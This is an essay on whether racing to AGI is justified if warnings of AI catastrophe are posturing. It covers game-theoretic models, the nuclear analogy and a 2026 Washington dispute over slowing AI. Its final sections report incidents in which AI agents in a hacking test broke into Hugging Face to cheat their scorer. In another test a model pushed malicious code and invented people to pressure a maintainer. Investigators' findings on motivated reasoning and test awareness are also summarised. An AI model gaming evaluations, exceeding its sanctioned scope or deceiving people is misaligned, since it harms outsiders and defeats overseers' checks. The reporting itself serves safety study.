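# Is racing to AGI justified if its risks are posturing? The argument and its comparison with nuclear weapons

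## The argument for racing and how nuclear weapons enter it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody knows how far off either is. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have since shortened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived.

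The most capable general models at a given time are called frontier AI. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead in building them, and their main foreign competitors are Chinese. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The original Sputnik was a Soviet satellite the size of a beach ball, launched in 1957, which Americans took as proof that they were falling behind (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). In June 2026, David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", estimated that the US led China by six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

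Companies are competing for customers, and governments for power. In either competition, racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be ahead of a rival, and giving up some caution to do so.

### The argument in four steps

Politicians and investors who want to race seldom lay out their reasoning in full. Put together from what they do say, it runs roughly like this:

1. A rival, in practice China, will build AGI anyway.
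2. Being second would be very costly, economically and militarily.
3. The warnings of catastrophe are posturing: people make them for marketing, favourable regulation or political advantage, and not because the danger is real.
4. So slowing down has a cost and no benefit, and the United States should build AGI as fast as it can.

Senior US politicians hold each of these views. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would lose America's edge to China, according to Reuters, as cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. President Trump described the stakes as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, one ought to ask whether the incumbent is the one who benefits (*In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*).

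The three premises are largely independent, so someone can accept any of them and deny the rest. Whether China will build AGI depends on Chinese plans, chips and engineers. How bad it would be to come second depends on what AGI does for whoever has it. Whether the warnings are posturing depends on the motives of the people who give them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he also warns that AI could escape human control. He wants American companies to slow down, but only by as much as their lead allows. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

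The argument relies heavily on the word "anyway", which means that China's choice does not depend on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too.

They also reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; it would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; a nation's security therefore depends on who gets it; and somebody else is racing or soon will be. This case does not assume that the risks are posturing, and many advocates of racing grant that they are real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of that lead for safety work at the critical moment. His argument differs from the one above, and discrediting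 the posturing claim would not refute it.

The payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use makes it easiest to see what the posturing claim adds. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the other country does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), but both countries end up worse off than if neither had raced.

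To account for some danger, the two authors lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing still wins, because 1 is more than the 0 a country gets for holding back while the other races. A moderate risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but a large one does, because a country racing alone can also lose control of what it builds. Once that risk lowers the lone racer's score from 4 to below the 3 for mutual restraint, the best response to restraint is restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is the case for superintelligence. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Which game the two countries are playing therefore depends on the size of the danger, and those who call the risks posturing assume it is zero without measuring it.

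### Insincere warnings and small dangers

Showing that warnings about AGI are insincere would not by itself show that the danger is small, because people's motives for warning of a danger don't determine whether it is real. Someone who sells smoke alarms gains from talk of fires, but houses do burn down. People can also be sincere about a danger that does not exist.

Public figures often switch between the two claims. In September 2026, during a dispute in Washington over slowing AI, Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News, 2026). An Anthropic researcher's resignation had set off the dispute, and that same month Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). People in a panic believe what they say, whereas people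 running a ploy may not. Both could be happening, since a few schemers could be frightening people who are sincere. Each claim would still need its own evidence. Lobbying records and private messages could show whether there is a ploy, and the behaviour of AI systems could show how large the danger is.

If the schemers exist, their testimony counts for less, and one would have to look for witnesses with no commercial interest. In 2023 a large group of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed were independent of the industry. Vance's question about incumbents does not apply to those experts, although their signatures do not show that the danger is large.

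The same suspicion applies to the first premise. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and technology companies do much of the lobbying behind it. OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. If a motive were enough to dismiss a warning about AI, it would also be enough to dismiss a warning about China, and it is better not to dismiss either on that basis.

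### Strong enough to win a contest, too weak to do harm

The argument for racing assumes that coming second would be intolerable and that caution is pointless. The first assumption requires AGI to be powerful enough to settle a contest between great powers, but the second requires it to be too weak to be dangerous, and it is hard to see how one technology could be both.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make racing to superintelligence seem worthwhile also make it dangerous. They say superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if two things were true. Progress would have to come in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and the technology would have to be able to defeat existing deterrents, including nuclear weapons. But a system that could overcome a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers'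 survival if they lost control of it, and theorists think loss of control is most likely when capabilities grow very fast. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a milder form of the same problem in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient instrument of the Chinese state when discussing China. Amodei can defend his position because it is consistent to fear both outcomes, but someone who calls the warnings posturing needs a different defense.

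The best reply is that a general-purpose technology, one used throughout the economy, can determine which countries lead while remaining a tool. Electricity and steam made some countries far richer and stronger than others, and no power station ever escaped its owners' control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* starts from the similar view that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. Bauschard imagines a more specific advantage, in which China can launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems can neither detect nor recover from. That would be a serious strategic gap even if the AI had no aims of its own.

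This reply shows that there is no contradiction, but it weakens the case for urgency. Technologies like electricity spread gradually, and a country that adopts them a little late can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that a country could turn progress in AI quickly into military dominance. They add that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody runs a race for GDP. If AI resembles electricity, being six months behind is a disadvantage, but not a large enough one to justify cutting corners. To argue that AI is both urgent and harmless, the proponent has to assume that it will arrive suddenly, shift the balance of power within months and always remain under human control.

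The atomic bomb was such a technology. It gave one country an abrupt military advantage and had no goals of its own. It is the racing side's best example, but it also weakens their case, because it was very dangerous even though it was fully obedient. AI could also do great harm without escaping human control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and only one is a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with ours. The others include a group using obedient AGI to seize power and one state starting a war to stop another from getting AGI. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone disarm a nuclear power with a first strike. If he is right, coming second would be less terrible than racers suppose. The main threat Fearon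 sees is that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which it could do by following its users' instructions exactly.

### Three uses of the nuclear analogy

Nuclear weapons come into this debate on every side, and people use them for three quite different purposes.

Some people use nuclear weapons to justify a race to AGI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme to acquire AGI like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner described the military advantage from superintelligence as "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In this argument, the lesson of nuclear weapons is that somebody was going to get the bomb, and it was better to be first.

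Others take the same history as a case for restraint. They draw their lesson from the decades after 1945, when people lived with a weapon that could end civilisation and slowly worked to limit it. This view appears in the 2023 extinction statement, which mentions nuclear war, and in the many proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

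Some reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI is software, is built by private companies, and has many peaceful uses. *Today’s AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the parallel with nuclear war a "misleadingly simple analogy" and instead likens AI to nuclear winter, an uncertain cascade of disruptions through global systems rather than one sudden blast.

Someone who rejects the nuclear analogy when arguing against AI treaties cannot consistently use the Manhattan Project to argue for racing. The usual reason for thinking that treaties would fail is that AI is a diffuse, general-purpose technology with no equivalent of a warhead to count. If so, AI may also have no equivalent of July 1945, when only one country had a working bomb.

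These discussions often use terms from nuclear policy. Arms control means agreements between rivals to limit weapons or their development. Nonproliferation means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups; for nuclear weapons, the main instrument is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. Katzke and Futerman give the example that the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major city to do so.

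Experts disagree about verification for AI, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike and so entangled that inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out clearly from ordinary civilian AI. They disagree partly because Vaynman and Volpe are discussing military AI in general, while Katzke and Futerman are discussing a single enormous project.

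### What scholars have done with the comparison

Academic writers have used the nuclear analogy more carefully than politicians have. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 studies. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web by keyword, read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which for her includes Cold War dynamics generally. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only sought to extend existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

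She sorts the 43 into four groups by the problem they address. The first covers the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and some tried to keep the research secret. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI laboratory could not count on keeping a lead long enough to do its safety work at the end. The second group covers international security and strategy. Writers in this group tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a weapon system. The third covers international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is both the most popular model and the most criticised. The fourth covers domestic safety regulation, where writers borrow from the licensing and liability rules for nuclear power stations.

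Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology are not much alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It also provides warnings about what failed, or about what worked for uranium but would not work for software, and these warnings teach through the differences between the technologies. Finally, it makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

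This is partly persuasive, but the review's selection rules favour it. An essay that found nothing to learn from nuclear history, and so recommended nothing, would not be among the 43. The review shows how the comparison can help scholars who study a case closely, but it cannot show how often the comparison misleads, least of all in speeches. It also doesn't support borrowing a nuclear policy wholesale, which, as Hatz says, requires close similarity. A Manhattan Project for AGI or an IAEA for AI would be that kind of borrowing.

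## September 2026: extinction warnings are called a hoax

The claim that AI's risks are posturing was made most publicly in September 2026. Within one week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, the heads of the leading American AI companies endorsed slower development, and President Trump called the danger a hoax.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging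 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A resignation and an estimate

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

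Much of Coxon's thread is about what other people believe. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check what he heard, but if he is right, the public warnings understate what insiders think, which is the opposite of the posturing claim.

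Coxon also discussed why people who believe this keep building. He thought many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he thought, but they expect nobody else to act responsibly and conclude that they must get there first. On his account, Anthropic races because it believes in the danger. He rejected that reasoning as a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take for everyone else. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

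Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

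Hubinger's estimate got most of the attention, although it is a personal judgement and he gave no calculation for it. His second statement, that Anthropic lacks a plan, is better evidence, because he runs the work he was describing and it is hard to see what Anthropic would gain from having him say this.

### Amodei's essay and its three steps

Dario Amodei said of his former employee, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). On Saturday 12 September, he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

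One, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similarly bad aims could do catastrophic harm. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expected the possible damage to grow as AI became more powerful. Several of the replies to him were about the end of the world, although the forecast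 he had dated was about the internet.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He was not proposing a halt. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now use the extra time to study these dangers.

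Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give employee-level access to a team from an outside organisation, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished products. He compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the other companies. The evaluators would make it possible to check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, though they would not slow anything down by themselves.

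In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law, for instance, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

In the last, global step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach whatever agreements they can with authoritarian governments, and would have to take the problem of verification seriously.

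Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order, but the global one is hard to leave out given how much time he hopes to gain. He hopes that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He also says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In June, David Sacks estimated that lead at six to nine months. If he was right, democracies could not safely gain even one year by themselves, and the rest would have to come from an agreement with China.

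There was little sign of one that weekend. On Sunday China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered his country, but he was worried that foreign powers would use it against China. He singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. A government with that fear might want limits on everyone's AI, or might want to catch up faster.

### What the other executives agreed to

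Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times of the responses to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes his AI business, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

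These endorsements differ considerably in strength. Musk's committed him to nothing, Hassabis supported a direction, and Altman made a promise. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI too would admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale can cost a company a lot, though companies do so for many reasons. Altman also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that he needed the government's help with international coordination.

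Berkowitz observed that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. He also suggested a self-interested reason for their change of heart. Data centres were unpopular, congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Calling for moderate limits may have been the industry's best chance of avoiding severe ones. That is a real commercial motive for the executives' statements of 12 September, but it does much less to explain the position of Coxon, who was leaving the industry and thought a temporary ban might be necessary.

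### Trump: a hoax and a conspiracy

Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network. He described AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" as "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Calling something a hoax means accusing it of being false and somebody of knowing that. To support the charge that the idea is false, Trump offered comparisons, calling it wilder than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX" and the "Global Warming Scam" in posts that RTL Today quoted in *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He did not argue about what AI systems can or cannot do, and "all other things bad" seems to cover harms that had already happened, including the July attack.

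Trump alleged "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said that only China was happy about it. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

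He meant the question as a criticism of the executives' business sense, but it also weakens the claim that they are posturing. If the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders are not asking for them in order to make money. The executives might expect the rules to be mild, or expect Congress never to pass them, but Trump said neither. The question also fits poorly with JD Vance's suspicion that incumbents ask for safety rules because they benefit from them.

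Trump opposed slowing down because of China. In Basu's paraphrase, he argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead. On 19 September he wrote that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, that he would keep it that way, and that he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

He still accepted control over AI, as long as he was the one exercising it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had in fact temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, which is a stronger measure than giving evaluators access. If a company can do things that a president has to stop, some of the danger is real, and the remaining disagreement is about who should deal with it.

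### Sacks: a complex, a psyop and a dare

Sacks said more than Trump about who was behind the warnings. He described AI alarmism as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's resignation, he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation), a military term for manipulating what people believe. Basu reports that they linked it to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI (models that anyone may download and run).

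The two theories blame different groups. One is that political operatives are frightening voters before an election, and to support it Sacks would need evidence that campaigners coordinated with people such as Coxon. The other is that AI companies are frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt competitors who give their models away. To support that, he could look in the companies' proposals for rules that would burden open models more than the companies' own.

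Late on the Saturday of Amodei's essay, Sacks proposed a test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz reports, their call to slow down would turn out to have been a play for regulatory capture or an election-time "psyop". (Regulatory capture is what happens when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.)

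It is a reasonable thing to ask, because a company gives up far more by slowing down than by issuing a warning. If the companies did slow down despite what they would lose, that would be good evidence that they meant what they said. But a company that believed every word of its warnings might still refuse to slow down alone, because it expected a less careful rival to take its place. Coxon said that Anthropic reasons this way, and the July statement made the same point about companies in general. A refusal to slow down therefore would not show whether a company was sincere.

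The dare is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's argument, made the same Saturday, that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. If so, a slowdown would have that effect whether it was voluntary or required by law. His objection to regulation is easier to understand than his objection to slowing down, and a person could oppose new rules and still want the companies to take more time.

Other critics who distrusted Amodei drew the opposite conclusion, which shows that someone can be as suspicious of Anthropic as Sacks is and still not want a race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf thought that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, neither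 Amodei nor his industry should set the pace. He saw the companies' financial interest as a reason for others to regulate them.

### Huang: a 0% chance, and "not faster than we should"

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power most advanced AI, so he too has money at stake in how fast the industry builds. He spoke often that month, and his statements did not all support the same conclusion.

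His narrowest claim about motive was the suggestion, reported by Hsiao (2026) in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, that alarm over AI-driven cyber risk doubles as a sales pitch. That is plausible, since frightened customers buy security products, but it explains warnings about hackers better than warnings about extinction.

On 14 September, Trump telephoned Huang during an on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. Huang did not use that word. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he called apocalyptic predictions "not grounded in science" and advised any company that thought it was losing control to slow down or stop for a while. The headline dates the remark about pacing to August, but Dina's account seems to place it at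 the September event, only days before Huang took a much harder line.

That came in an interview with CBS News, which released an excerpt on 18 September. Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying that warnings to the contrary made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added, "I don't know what their motives are." Huang infers bad motives from his own puzzlement, but the people giving the warnings could be honestly mistaken, or he could have missed something.

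The claim of a 0% chance of human extinction within four years is more defensible than it sounds. Four years is a short time, and anyone who predicts extinction that soon should explain publicly, in detail, how it would happen. If "0%" is ordinary speech for "extremely unlikely", many people hold the same view. But the claim applies only to the boldest warnings. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, to about 2036, and Amodei forecast a crippled internet, which could happen without killing anyone.

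Huang's standard of evidence also counts against his own estimate of exactly zero. On 23 September the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI and had put the chance of societal collapse from AI at 10 to 20%. Huang replied that this figure is "not grounded on science", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Hinton largely agrees. He told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess" because there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. But if there is too little evidence to support 10%, there is also too little to support exactly zero, so the size of the danger remains unknown.

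Huang's view of speed was the most moderate of the three. "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should," he told CBS, adding that compromising safety "can't happen". Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he told Klein companies should not ship models they cannot control, and that he backed auditors. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe. Taken literally, that is harsher than anything in Amodei's three steps.

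The two men disagree about how to make companies careful. Huang regards safety as mainly an engineering problem for each company, with existing civil and criminal law to punish those who fail. Amodei thinks competition pushes even careful companies to hurry, so they have to slow down together. Huang is suspicious of that proposal. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said. Hong does not record which laws he meant, but antitrust law is a likely candidate, since competitors may need some relief from it to coordinate. The suspicion is fair, because companies that may legally agree to go slower could use the permission to keep prices up or rivals out. Huang's own approach also has a gap, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the possible damage far exceeds what it could pay, and Amodei was warning about damage on that scale.

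### From September to December

The companies did part of what Sacks had dared them to do. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Altman and Amodei thus kept their promises, but neither arrangement is a slowdown.

In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, an estimate like Hubinger's depends on what people do next. The sequel was also more specific about law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded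 evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Trump's language changed more than Amodei's did. On 19 September, five days after the "hoax" posts, he said he would create an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force and appoint an AI "czar", but gave no name or date. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This was close to the condition Amodei had set in September. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

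In September Trump dismissed "all other things bad" about AI as a hoax, but by November he was speaking of bad elements that somebody had to manage. Although his claim about the facts had softened a great deal, he opposed strong regulation almost as much as before. This suggests that his opposition never depended on the risks being a hoax. He relied on the race with China throughout, and people who want to change his mind about speed would have to address that premise.

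## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the posturing claim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results.) Nobody had told the agents to do it. Amodei later cited the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI let outsiders read the agents' logs, so this is one warning that people can check against what happened.

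OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test, ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had relaxed some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see what the models could do.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to an "autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

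### What METR found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning the models write out before they act, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. METR says it flagged every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

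About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the specified way, and agents stuck on those targets looked for another way to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They went looking for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face. Early news reports said they were after the answers, but METR thinks learning about the scorer mattered more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road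 ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test never made that check.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours joined the attack. METR found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research on cheating to help everyone on the board. In reasoning published by OpenAI, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and, soon after, "Yet goal solution."

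The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The three of them also had far too much text to read, so they left most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says it found no lies in that analysis but cannot rule them out.

### The UK test of Mythos 5

Two weeks after the attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident during a hacking challenge that seven models attempted a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos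 5 took such actions.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model did not escape. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking and had not told the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the permitted solution look impossible, but the model behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

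In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so perhaps it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Then they let the model carry on in a simulation, where it couldn't harm anyone.

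With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So the model's mistake about who was real explains little of what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let it continue. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they say their evidence is indirect.

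They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of samples, and two never did.

These percentages are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it may have assumed that nobody could get hurt. Anthropic's later models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

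### From misconduct in a test to extinction

Both incidents show that frontier models will sometimes attack outsiders to finish a task, without being asked and even after writing that they should not. At least three laboratories have had this problem. Anthropic has disclosed four other cases in which a testing partner connected Claude to the internet by mistake, and Meta has disclosed a similar one.

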